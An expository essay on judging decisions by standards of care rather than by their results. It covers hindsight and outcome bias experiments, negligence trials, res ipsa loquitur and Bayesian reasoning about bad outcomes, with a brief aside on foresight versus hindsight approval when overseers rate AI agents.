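# Judging decisions by standards of care rather than results in law and medicine

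## Judging a decision apart from its result

A standard of care is the level of conduct that a court or professional body expects of a decision, such as what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same position. A doctor whose patient dies is legally negligent only if the treatment fell below that standard and so caused the death. Hospitals reviewing a clinician's work and judges reviewing a failed business deal often ask, similarly, whether the choice was reasonable when it was made, although by then they nearly always know how it turned out. As Roese and Vohs note in *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the psychological research, the law of many countries allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. An evaluation limited in this way is a foresight judgment.

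A doctor's choice of treatment sets the risks, and chance then determines the result. Suppose that treatment A kills 2 patients in 100, treatment B kills 5 in 100, and they are otherwise alike. A doctor who knows these figures should choose A. If 1,000 doctors choose A and another 1,000 choose B, each for a single patient, then on average 20 doctors in the first group lose their patient and 950 in the second group do not. A judge who looks only at results condemns those 20 for a correct choice and praises those 950 for a bad one. That makes 970 wrong verdicts out of 2,000, slightly fewer than the 1,000 expected from tossing a coin.

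Much of the difficulty in judging a decision by its result comes from looking at one case at a time. Anyone with all 2,000 records would see 50 deaths with one treatment and 20 with the other, and could tell which to avoid in future. That comparison is evidence about the treatments, but it comes too late to help the doctors who had already chosen.

### Hindsight bias

People who try to set a result aside often fail, in two ways that psychologists distinguish. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more foreseeable than it was, once one knows that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it ended badly, even when one knows that the risks were the same. Suppose a doctor chose treatment A, which carried a 2 in 100 risk of death, and the patient died. Someone with hindsight bias comes to believe that the risk must have looked more like 10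 in 100, while someone with outcome bias accepts the 2 in 100 figure but still rates the decision as worse because the patient died.

The founding experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975, and Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) reprints the original paper. Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He then listed four possible outcomes, in this case a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group got nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four read something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

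In one run, students who had read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, and students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran the test six times, using four different events, for 24 comparisons. In every comparison, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed how relevant students found the details. One sentence in the passage said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Warning signs in an accident report stand out in the same way because the reader already knows about the accident.

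These students may not have made a mistake. Nobody knows the correct probability of a Gurkha victory, and a result can legitimately teach a reader something about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff conceded this, but two further experiments largely meet the objection. In one, 80 students learned an ending and then had to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave the reported outcomes probabilities 9.2 points higher than students who really had not known. In the other, 94 students guessed how fellow students who did not know the ending would answer, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Both tasks have something close to a right answer, because the responses can be compared with those of uninformed students, and both resemble what a court asks of a juror.

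The original result is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate it. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, a fairly substantial effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although they found a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis. The atlas counts Pinto (2024) as another failed replication, but its title and the wording of its result are so close to those of Seda and colleagues that the two may well share data.

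*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective, reports that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real settings, including mock trials, so the case for hindsight bias does not depend on the Gurkha study. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. This is a problem for courts, because an instruction to disregard the result is the easiest remedy they have.

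### Outcome bias

Fischhoff's students shifted their estimates of a probability. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether a result would still sway people who were told the probability. They asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

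The instructions told the students to rate the decision itself and the quality of the thinking behind it. On average, they rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70. The design probably understates the effect, because each student rated both versions of a case and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, even though the versions were spaced well apart. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

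Baron and Hershey then used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, because the students might have disbelieved the story and suspected that a physician whose patient died had missed something. With a fair wheel, the gambler could not have missed anything that would predict the result. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, his decision received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, his decision was rated higher if he would have lost the gamble than if he would have won.

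The last of their five experiments is the most telling, because the luckier person was the worse decision-maker. Each of 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and switched to the half-red deck. Switching was right if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, since a red card is some evidence that the unknown deck is rich in red. Of the 29 students whose classmate won both times, and so had switched wrongly, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost both times, and so had switched rightly, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

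Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one ending. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was wider when the physician had decided (1.36 points) than when the patient had (0.86). This is much firmer evidence than the original study of 20 students, though it covers a single scenario. No group rated the decision without reading an ending, so the results don't show whether success raises a rating, failure lowers it, or both.

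Only 44 participants in the study said that the outcome should not count. They too showed the bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96, but most of the others were judging in the way they thought proper. Researchers have argued about whether to call this a bias, and Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, defended studying the habit without first deciding whether it is an error. In the bypass case, "bias" seems right when the question is how good the decision was, because the reader already has the odds that the physician had, and the patient's death adds no information about them.

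A reliable record of the odds at the time of the decision should help against hindsight bias, since the judge does not have to rely on an impression of them. It does not prevent outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey's students had such a record and still showed the bias.

### Why judge conduct, and why judge results

The oldest argument for judging conduct rather than results is fairness. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, describe two drivers, both alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of one car and dies, while the other driver reaches work without incident. Kneer and Skoczen trace to Kant the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Under that principle, the drivers deserve the same blame. Philosophers discuss such cases as moral luck.

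Kneer and Skoczen tested the intuition with a story about a farmer who spends her flood-protection money on new kitchens for her workers. People who read only the version with a fatal flood blamed her 0.70 standard deviations more than people who read only the version without one. When another group saw both versions side by side, the difference in blame fell to 0.49, and the difference in negligence ratings fell from 0.61 to 0.26. Over 60% of that group blamed both farmers equally, but they split almost evenly on whether to punish them equally. So when people can see the luck involved, most think fault should be judged by conduct, but they are much less sure that punishment should be.

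Judging decisions by their results can also discourage people from taking worthwhile risks. Measured only in years of life, the bypass operation is worth doing, because 92% of patients can expect about 15 more years and 8% get none, an average of 13.8, compared with 10 without surgery. But a physician who expects to be condemned after every death will do best by refusing to operate. Roese and Vohs describe the same effect in companies, where managers who blame staff for failures that seem predictable only in hindsight may make people wary of new initiatives. Fischhoff called it "unfair and self-defeating" to harshly criticize people for errors in a fallible system while doing nothing to improve the system.

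Judging by results has its own advantages, the first being that results are easier to see. A court can establish that a car hit a pedestrian far more easily than it can establish that the driver was reading a text message. The judge also doesn't need to understand the decision. Someone who knows little about surgery can tell whether a patient survived, but not whether the surgeon chose well. Baron and Hershey accept a version of this argument. They distinguish what only the decision-maker knew from what the judge also knows, and they allow that outcomes can be a fair guide when the decision-maker had a lot of private information and the judge has little else to go on. They add that this holds especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

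Under strict liability, a result-based alternative to negligence, whoever causes the harm pays for it, regardless of the care taken. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* gives the main exceptions, for victims who caused their own injury or knowingly accepted the risk. American law applies the rule to abnormally dangerous activities, among others. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes the factors courts should weigh in identifying these activities, which include a high degree of risk, the likelihood of great harm and the inability of reasonable care to remove the danger. Some scholars would apply strict liability much more widely. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a 1980 article by Rizzo, who preferred it to negligence in general, partly because foreseeability is so ambiguous when technology keeps changing.

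Strict liability is not open to the charge of outcome bias because it requires no judgment of the decision. If it applied to the 2,000 doctors, those who chose A would pay for 20 deaths and those who chose B for 50. Nobody would have to call the 20 unlucky doctors who chose A incompetent, and doctors would have a reason to prefer A even if the court understood neither treatment. But payment by results gives good incentives only to the extent that the good results count as well as the bad. A surgeon who paid for every death and received nothing for the added years of life would have the same reason to refuse the bypass operation as one who feared blame.

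The same choice arises in training AI agents. An overseer is the person, group or system whose ratings determine what an agent learns to do. It can rate an action before seeing the result (foresight approval) or afterwards (hindsight approval). The choice matters most for approval-directed agents, which pick whatever action the overseer would rate most highly. Baron and Hershey wrote about human judges, but their reasoning suggests that an overseer has more reason to look at results the more information the agent has that the overseer lacks.

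## Negligence and hindsight: the drawbridge experiment

Negligence trials require a foresight judgment from people who already know that someone got hurt. The plaintiff, the person suing, must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*). A breach is conduct below the standard of care, judged on what the defendant knew or should have known before the injury. Causation and damage depend on what happened, so a jury has to study the accident closely to decide them but disregard it when deciding breach.

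The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an injury without it, and L the loss if the injury happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

Suppose a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, and a city can prevent it by paying someone $100,000 a year. If the chance of a flood is 5% a year, the expected loss is $50,000 and the city can reasonably save its money. If the chance is 15%, the expected loss is $150,000 and the city should pay. The expected loss equals the cost of prevention at 10%. After a flood, a court can usually work out the cost of prevention (B) and the loss (L) from invoices and repair bills, but it has to reconstruct the probability (P). A juror who raises their estimate of P from 8% to 12% because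 the flood happened will judge a reasonable decision negligent.

### The experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski used these figures, so only P was left to decide. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a slide show with a 30-minute soundtrack recorded by actors. In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that carries no traffic in winter. An operator on duty all winter could raise the bridge if ice or debris jammed beneath it and threatened a flood.

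A foresight group of 25 students heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire the operator. A hindsight group of 26 heard a civil trial in which the city had decided against hiring. In the bridge's first winter, a barge broke loose and lodged under the bridge with chunks of ice, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. The bakery sued. A third group of 25 heard the same trial with added warnings about hindsight.

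The same six witnesses gave practically identical evidence in every version, and it left plenty of room for disagreement. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels on 14 occasions in the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years but could not recall any particular occasion. All three groups learned that the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The trial groups were also told to use only the information available when the city decided.

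In the foresight group, six of the 25 students (24%) chose to hire the operator. In the hindsight group, 15 of 26 (57.7%) found the city liable for not hiring one, though about three quarters of the foresight group had made the same choice. The warnings made almost no difference. Of the 25 students who heard them, 14 (56%) found the city liable.

Students' estimates of the flood's probability were also significantly higher in hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski report that students who wanted the operator or found the city liable gave an average of 15.85% in foresight and 17.78% in hindsight, while the others gave 7.03% and 6.53%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so hindsight mostly changed how many students ended up above the 10% line. Weighted by the number of students in each group, the averages come to about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. That shift of about four points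 was enough to reverse the majority because the evidence had put the case close to the line.

The students may also have chosen a verdict first and then picked a number to fit it. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out. In that case, knowing about the flood still changed the verdicts, but not necessarily by making the flood seem more foreseeable. The comparison has other weaknesses. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame, and the students decided alone, without instructions on the burden of proof. Sanchirico (2003) adds in *Finding Error* that such research often fails to separate bias from a rational use of the outcome as evidence.

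It is also possible that the foresight group was wrong, since people may underestimate dangers before they materialise. Kamin and Rachlinski answer that this would not help the city, because the law is supposed to hold defendants only to the precautions that seemed reasonable beforehand. A city that expected jurors to judge like the hindsight group would hire the operator even if it honestly estimated the risk at 9%, spending $100,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $90,000.

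### Judges and other professionals

Hindsight also biased professional judges in a 2016 experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. The 84 German judges, who were 31 years old on average and had between one and eight years of trial experience, each read a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable, and as a result they found negligence more often. The two groups did not differ when they rated how foreseeable harm in general had been, perhaps because those without the outcome had to guess what kind of harm the question meant.

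Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, ran two much larger experiments with 1,729 professionals who deal with insolvent companies. Most were lawyers, accountants or insolvency practitioners, and only 73 said they were judges. They read about a new chief executive's risky plan to rescue a failing company. In the first experiment, people who learned that the company went bankrupt estimated that the chance of bankruptcy had been 52.1%, compared with 48.5% among those who read no ending. The two groups differed more in their opinion of the plan, which they rated 6.19 and 4.83 respectively on an 11-point scale where higher is worse. In the second experiment, which asked people to divide 100% among three possible endings, the estimate for bankruptcy rose from 34.0% to 41.9%.

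The results for legal responsibility were mixed. In the first experiment, knowing about the bankruptcy raised the average rating from 2.39 to 2.82 on a seven-point scale. In the second, there was no real difference between the averages (3.28 and 3.32), but people who had read no ending were first asked to imagine the bankruptcy, so both groups had it in mind when they answered.

Kamin and Rachlinski describe a study in which students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit over an illegal police search. They sympathised more with the man suing when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence, although the result has no bearing on whether a search was legal. Some research on judges is more reassuring. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which judges ignored what a search had found, and a 1998 study in which judges showed less hindsight bias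 than mock jurors. But they also cite a meta-analysis that found no difference between experts and other people, so legal training is not a dependable safeguard.

### Which remedies work

Courts routinely tell jurors that a bad outcome does not prove negligence. Temple Law School's *I'm Not an Eye Doctor* discusses a court that saw no need for an expert to explain hindsight bias, because it thought the average juror already knows that "hindsight is 20/20". The drawbridge experiment suggests that knowing this does little to reduce the bias. In the version with a warning, the judge used the same phrase and asked jurors to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer asked them to picture a winter without a flood, with an operator sitting in a booth for nothing.

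Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the warning failed because nobody had to act on it. In the experiments where thinking about other outcomes had worked, people had to write down reasons or supporting facts. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) reviews several of these experiments. In one, Lowe and Reckers asked members of an Arizona jury pool to rate the work of auditors whose client later went bankrupt. The average rating was 4.91 among people who didn't know about the bankruptcy and 2.97 among those who did. It was 4.21 among people who knew about the bankruptcy but first considered other possible endings, estimated their chances and added one of their own, which removed roughly two thirds of the gap.

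A defence lawyer's closing speech may also reduce hindsight bias. Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, tested one on mock jurors. The lawyer told them that the plaintiff wanted them to be Monday-morning quarterbacks, an American term for people who criticise a game once it is over, and ended by asking them not to second-guess the defendants. By Peters's account, 29% of people found negligence without knowing the outcome, 57% did when they knew it, and 37% did when they knew it but had heard the speech. Stallard and Worthington's 1999 erratum corrects one measure in the table that Peters cites, so his percentages may need correcting. The Jury Expert (2013), a magazine on trial practice, describes a defence that reduced findings of negligence among mock jurors. Its elements included a plausible alternative outcome and repeated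 appeals to think about the period before the accident.

These jurors only had to listen, so Kamin and Rachlinski's explanation cannot fully account for the failure of their own warning. Their small sample may be part of the reason. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of 20 percentage points.

Kneer and Skoczen also used their story of the farmer and the flood to compare three remedies. When people estimated the risk before learning the ending, the gap in negligence ratings between the fatal and harmless versions fell from 0.61 to 0.46 standard deviations, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Showing people both endings before telling them which one had happened worked better. It left no statistically significant gap in negligence ratings and roughly halved the gap in blame, from 0.94 to 0.48.

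The most effective remedy was an expert witness who said that the chance of a flood that year was 5%. This almost eliminated the gap in estimated probability and left a gap of 0.28 in negligence, which was not significant. More than half of the participants still put the risk above 5%. Participants also continued to blame the farmer more when people had died, which fits the earlier evidence that outcome bias persists when people know the odds. The remedy depends on having a figure that both sides accept. There was no such figure in the drawbridge trial, and the witnesses were arguing about the probability of a flood.

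A more drastic remedy is to split the trial so that the jury decides whether the defendant was negligent before it hears evidence about the plaintiff's injuries. Peters cites a 1963 study by Zeisel and Callahan in which defendants won 34% of ordinary trials and 56% of split ones. In a later experiment with mock trials, splitting reduced the plaintiffs' success rate from 87.5% to 62.5%, although those who won received more money. Hindsight bias may account for only part of these large effects. The jurors still knew there had been an accident, and hearing less about the injuries may have made them less sympathetic to the plaintiff.

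Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler proposed a cleverer way to split trials in 1998, in which the jury decides what the defendant should have done before learning what the defendant did. It suits a doctor who had to choose between two dangerous treatments, since either could have led to a lawsuit. It would not have helped Duluth, because jurors who knew that an operator would have prevented the flood could tell from the lawsuit that there was no operator. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think German courts could not split trials, partly because negligence offences there require a harm that the defendant could have foreseen, so the judge has to know what the harm was. They suggest giving expert witnesses in medical cases only the information the doctor had at the time.

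### Rachlinski: the law has already adapted

Rachlinski argued in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998) that courts had been working around hindsight bias since long before psychologists named it. He returned to the argument in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (2000), where he compares the law to civil engineering. Engineers cannot calculate exactly how much support a building needs, so they multiply their estimate by a safety factor of between three and eight. This keeps the building standing even though the estimate is no more accurate. Courts, in his view, cannot get an accurate estimate of P from people who know what happened, so they try not to rely on one.

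One way to limit hindsight bias is to use a standard that existed before the accident. Doctors who followed customary medical practice are generally not liable, and in other negligence cases compliance with a custom or a safety regulation counts as evidence of care. If a regulation had set out when drawbridges need winter operators, the jury could have focused on whether Duluth had complied with it. Courts also keep jurors from hearing about safety improvements that the defendant made after the accident, and they dismiss lawsuits in which a bad outcome is the only evidence of negligence. They defer to company directors on business decisions and do not hold them liable for ordinary negligence.

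In patent law, for example, an invention does not qualify for a patent if it was obvious, but most good inventions look obvious once someone has explained them. Courts therefore look at facts that hindsight cannot easily distort, such as whether the invention filled a long-unmet need.

All these rules have drawbacks. An industry's customs may be careless, and a repair made after an accident can be relevant evidence. Rachlinski accepts that courts may overreact, and claims only that worry about hindsight partly explains the rules. An economic model by Bigus and Georgiou also raises doubts about deference as a remedy. In the model, auditors expect judges to be biased by hindsight, so they take more care than is worthwhile. Making auditors liable only for gross negligence, a far more serious departure from proper care, generally does not solve the problem.

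Rachlinski also found an area where courts had failed to adapt. English courts once gave trustees, who invest money for others, a short list of approved investments that at first contained only government bonds. A trustee who bought anything else and lost money had to make up the loss, so trustees kept to safe investments with low returns. Rachlinski argues that judges notice other people's biases more readily than their own, so they write protective rules for cases that juries decide, but judges usually decide trust cases themselves. Accounting for this failure makes the theory more credible than a claim that the law always adapts, although it rests largely on a single counterexample.

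His premise that nothing suitable for a courtroom can remove the bias now looks too strong. In Kneer and Skoczen's study, expert testimony nearly removed the bias from estimates of probability, and courts routinely hear expert witnesses. But where no reliable estimate of the probability exists, the case for a standard set in advance is as strong as before.

### Peters: trials are not experiments

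Peters accepts that hindsight bias is real but objects to changing the law in defendants' favour because of it. His first reason is that jurors in a real trial have more at stake than students in a laboratory. They hear much more evidence, must answer to others for their verdict, and have to debate it with fellow jurors who may see the case differently. In the few studies of group discussion that he found, which used groups of three to five people, discussion slightly reduced hindsight bias.

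He also argues that other features of the system favour defendants. In a survey of Delaware jurors who had heard injury claims against businesses, four in five agreed that people are too quick to sue, and only a third thought that most people who sue have legitimate grievances. In one set of medical cases, doctors won 58% of the trials that their insurer's own consultants had classed as indefensible. This is evidence against the idea that juries are hard on doctors. However, the consultants also knew that the patient had come to harm, so hindsight may have led them to class some defensible cases as indefensible, which would make the juries look more lenient than they were.

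Most victims of negligence never sue. Peters cites a Californian study in which one in ten patients injured by negligence filed a claim, and a New York study that found one claim for every 7.6 such injuries. Careless doctors so pay for only a fraction of the harm they do, and he suggests that harsh verdicts may partly make up for this. Under what economists call the theory of the second best, correcting only one of two offsetting faults can make a system worse. Peters would therefore try more even-handed changes first, including split trials, unanimous verdicts and an earlier explanation of the burden of proof.

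The argument about unfiled claims works better for deterrence than for fairness. A careful doctor whom a jury wrongly finds negligent gains nothing when careless colleagues escape lawsuits. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the great majority of cases settle before trial, which leaves lawyers and their clients to judge the defendant's conduct in hindsight without the safeguards of a jury, such as deliberation.

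## What a bad result can prove: the falling barrel of flour

A bad result can sometimes be strong evidence of carelessness. On 18 July 1863, Joseph Byrne was walking past Abel Boadle's flour shop in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell on him from an upstairs window. The accident left him permanently lame, and he sued for £700, according to Webb's history of the case, *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007).

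Byrne could not show what Boadle's workers had done wrong. *Byrne v. Boadle*, in the English Reports, sets out his evidence. One witness noticed the barrel only when it struck Byrne, and another saw it falling but did not know why. Byrne himself remembered nothing of the blow. The only other witness was a surgeon, who described the injuries. The trial judge ruled that there was no evidence of negligence and dismissed the claim, although the jury had put the damages at £50 in case a higher court disagreed.

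Boadle's barrister told the Court of Exchequer in London that the workers might have been lowering the barrel with "the utmost care". He said that a claimant must produce positive evidence of negligence, and that it would be dangerous to let a sympathetic jury presume it. Chief Baron Pollock, the senior judge, answered that in some cases one can say *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". He thought a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that it was "preposterous" to expect Byrne to call witnesses from the warehouse. Baron Bramwell added that Byrne could not know what had happened, while Boadle knew and had chosen not to tell the jury. All four judges found for Byrne.

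Courts had already presumed negligence in some railway accidents. Webb thinks the judges took the practical step of extending that presumption to an ordinary merchant because they wanted a fair result for an injured pedestrian.

### When the accident is enough

*Res ipsa loquitur* is now the name of a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) quotes the test from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The accident must be of a type that ordinarily happens because of negligence by a class of people to which the defendant belongs. Earlier courts applied the doctrine only if the claimant had no other evidence of what happened. Most courts no longer require the defendant to have better access to the facts, since each side can now obtain the other's documents before trial.

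Lawyers have long disagreed about how far the doctrine goes. Webb notes that in most American jurisdictions the jury may infer negligence but does not have to. In others it must find for the claimant unless the defendant produces contrary evidence.

In a standard example from surgery, a team leaves a sponge in a patient's abdomen, and the jury does not need an expert to explain that this seldom happens without negligence. A fatal heart attack after an operation is a far worse result but weaker evidence of negligence, because patients of careful surgeons have heart attacks too.

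### The arithmetic

The difference between the sponge and the heart attack is one of likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the harm if the decision-maker was careless, divided by its probability if he or she was careful. It enters a simple formula, a form of Bayes's rule:

odds of carelessness after the harm = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of carelessness before anyone takes the harm into account. If 10% of decisions of a given kind are careless, the prior odds are 1 to 9. If harm follows 5% of careless decisions and 2% of careful ones, the likelihood ratio is 2.5. The new odds of carelessness are 2.5 to 9, or a probability of about 22%.

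Out of 1,000 decisions, the 100 careless ones lead to 5 harms and the 900 careful ones lead to 18. Harm therefore raises the probability that a decision was careless from 10% to about 22%, but 18 of the 23 decisions that ended in harm were careful. A good result is even weaker evidence. Of the 977 decisions that ended well, 95 were careless, so the probability of carelessness falls only from 10% to 9.7%.

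If the harm is instead a thousand times more likely after carelessness, as it might be with the sponge, the odds of negligence become 1,000 to 9, a probability of about 99%. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that negligence is more likely than not. With a 10% prior, that requires a likelihood ratio above 9.

Even a very rare accident may not prove carelessness, because the proof depends on how much rarer the accident is when people take care. If it follows 2 in 10,000 careless operations and 1 in 10,000 careful ones, it is only twice as likely after carelessness, and the probability of carelessness rises from 10% to 18%.

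The answer also depends heavily on the prior. Wittlin reports that Judge Richard Posner and the legal scholar Edward Cheng would have an unbiased court start from even odds. A ratio of 2.5 would then give a probability of 71%, and the claimant would win on the accident alone. Wittlin would rather have jurors start from their sense of how common carelessness generally is and then adjust for the harm. This seems the better approach if the aim is an accurate verdict, because starting from even odds means assuming, for example, that careless lane changes are as common as careful ones. But jurors rarely know the true rate, so when the ratio is weak, a court that relies on it is relying largely on their guess.

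### Evidence or bias

A juror who becomes more suspicious after learning of an accident may therefore be reasoning correctly. For Sanchirico, this depends on whose knowledge the juror is judging. People estimating what they themselves would have thought without knowing the result should give it no weight. But like Baron and Hershey, he thinks it can be rational to give the result weight when judging someone else, who may have been in a position to know about the danger and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew.

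An accident is some evidence that the situation was dangerous, and if it was dangerous, someone in a position to notice is more likely to have realised it.

Sanchirico shows how this works in a proposed experiment with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter chooses an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball, shows it only to the first of two groups of people and puts it back. The second group should think it 50% likely that the first group saw red. The experimenter then draws another ball from the same urn in front of everyone, and it is red. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so the probability that the first group saw red rises to (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25), or 62.5%.

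The second group made no mistake in using a later event to revise its opinion of what other people knew earlier. Similarly, a microwave oven that explodes in a customer's home is evidence that others exploded in the manufacturer's laboratory. But a later event is weaker evidence of what people knew than of the underlying fact. The mostly red urn is three times as likely as the other to produce a red ball, but a red ball is only 1.67 times as likely if the first group saw red as if it saw black.

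This complicates the drawbridge experiment. Sanchirico points out that the city had built and operated the bridge, so jurors could reasonably suspect that it knew more than they did about what might get stuck beneath it. Some of the increase in liability may have come from sound inference. He also warns that if jurors make too little use of results as evidence, hindsight bias may compensate, and removing it would then make verdicts worse. He did not run the urn experiment or measure the size of either effect. His argument also leaves much of Fischhoff's evidence intact, because the students who guessed how uninformed classmates would answer had no reason to think those classmates had private information.

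Wittlin developed this idea into a framework for courts. She calls a result "hindsight evidence" when someone offers it to prove how likely the harm was or how good the decision was. Such evidence is relevant if its likelihood ratio differs from one and it bears on a question of fact. For example, if a police officer says he searched a car because it smelled of burnt marijuana, his account is more believable if he found marijuana than if he found none.

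A result has no bearing on a question of pure judgment. Wittlin imagines a father who bets half of his children's money on black at roulette. As with Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, everyone can know the odds, so whether he wins is no evidence of whether the bet was prudent. Likewise, if a $1,000,000 treatment has a 25% chance of saving a patient's life and a $50,000 treatment has a 15% chance, whether the patient lives is no evidence of which treatment was worth its price.

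Many negligence cases fall in between and depend on whether the defendant should have recognised the danger. Wittlin expects courts to leave this to jurors' own judgment in everyday matters such as driving, where hindsight evidence would not help them. She thinks a result can help show whether a professional followed accepted practice, a subject on which courts already hear experts. This assumes that accepted practice leads to better results than the alternatives.

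Relevant evidence can still mislead a jury. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof. That value depends on the other evidence, so proof of a bad result adds little when a video already shows what the defendant did. Wittlin thinks courts should admit hindsight evidence more often than they do.

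The formula suggests that excluding evidence of the result would do the most good when the result is weak evidence of carelessness. If a juror with a 10% prior overestimates every likelihood ratio fourfold, a ratio of 2.5 becomes 10, and the probability of carelessness goes from 22% to 53%, enough to change the verdict. A ratio of 1,000 becomes 4,000, but the probability only goes from 99.1% to 99.8%. The bias therefore hardly matters when the result is strong evidence, such as a sponge left in the abdomen.

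The bias also matters more in close cases. In one study that Wittlin reviews, a third of mock jurors who did not know of any accident thought a railway should stop running trains on a hazardous track, and two thirds of those who knew of an accident judged the railway reckless. In another, only 9% of mock jurors found a dangerous patient's therapist negligent when they did not know what the patient had done, compared with 24% when they knew the patient had become violent. The bias made adverse verdicts more common in both studies, but it produced a majority only in the first.

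### Why a worse injury may prove nothing more

A severe injury is sometimes stronger proof of negligence than a mild one, and jurors may be tempted to treat it that way. Wittlin compares three advisers who each recommend a "safe" investment. The investments then lose 2%, 40% and 99% of their value. Competent advisers often have small losses, but they seldom lose nearly everything.

In many accidents, though, carelessness affects whether harm happens, but how bad the harm is depends on chance. In the earlier example, harm follows 5% of careless decisions and 2% of careful ones. If half of the people harmed die, however careful the decision was, then death follows 2.5% of careless decisions and 1% of careful ones. The likelihood ratio is still 2.5, so a court that already knows about the harm learns nothing more about the decision from the death.

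The fall of Boadle's barrel would have been equally good evidence of negligence if the barrel had missed Byrne and burst on the pavement, because where Byrne was in the street had nothing to do with how the workers handled it. The severity of an injury is further evidence of negligence only when carelessness makes the harm worse as well as more frequent, as speeding does in car crashes. How bad an injury was likely to be is a separate matter, and is already part of the loss in Judge Hand's formula.

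### What poor returns can prove

Investment managers are harder to judge from a bad result than warehouse workers, because careful managers often have bad results. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private workplace retirement plans. It requires plan managers to show the care and skill of a prudent person "under the circumstances then prevailing", so it calls for a foresight judgment. *3rd Circ. ERISA Ruling Stresses Process Over Perfect Returns*, an article by lawyers in Law360, likewise concludes from a recent ruling on Quest Diagnostics that a sound process defeats a claim even if the returns were imperfect.

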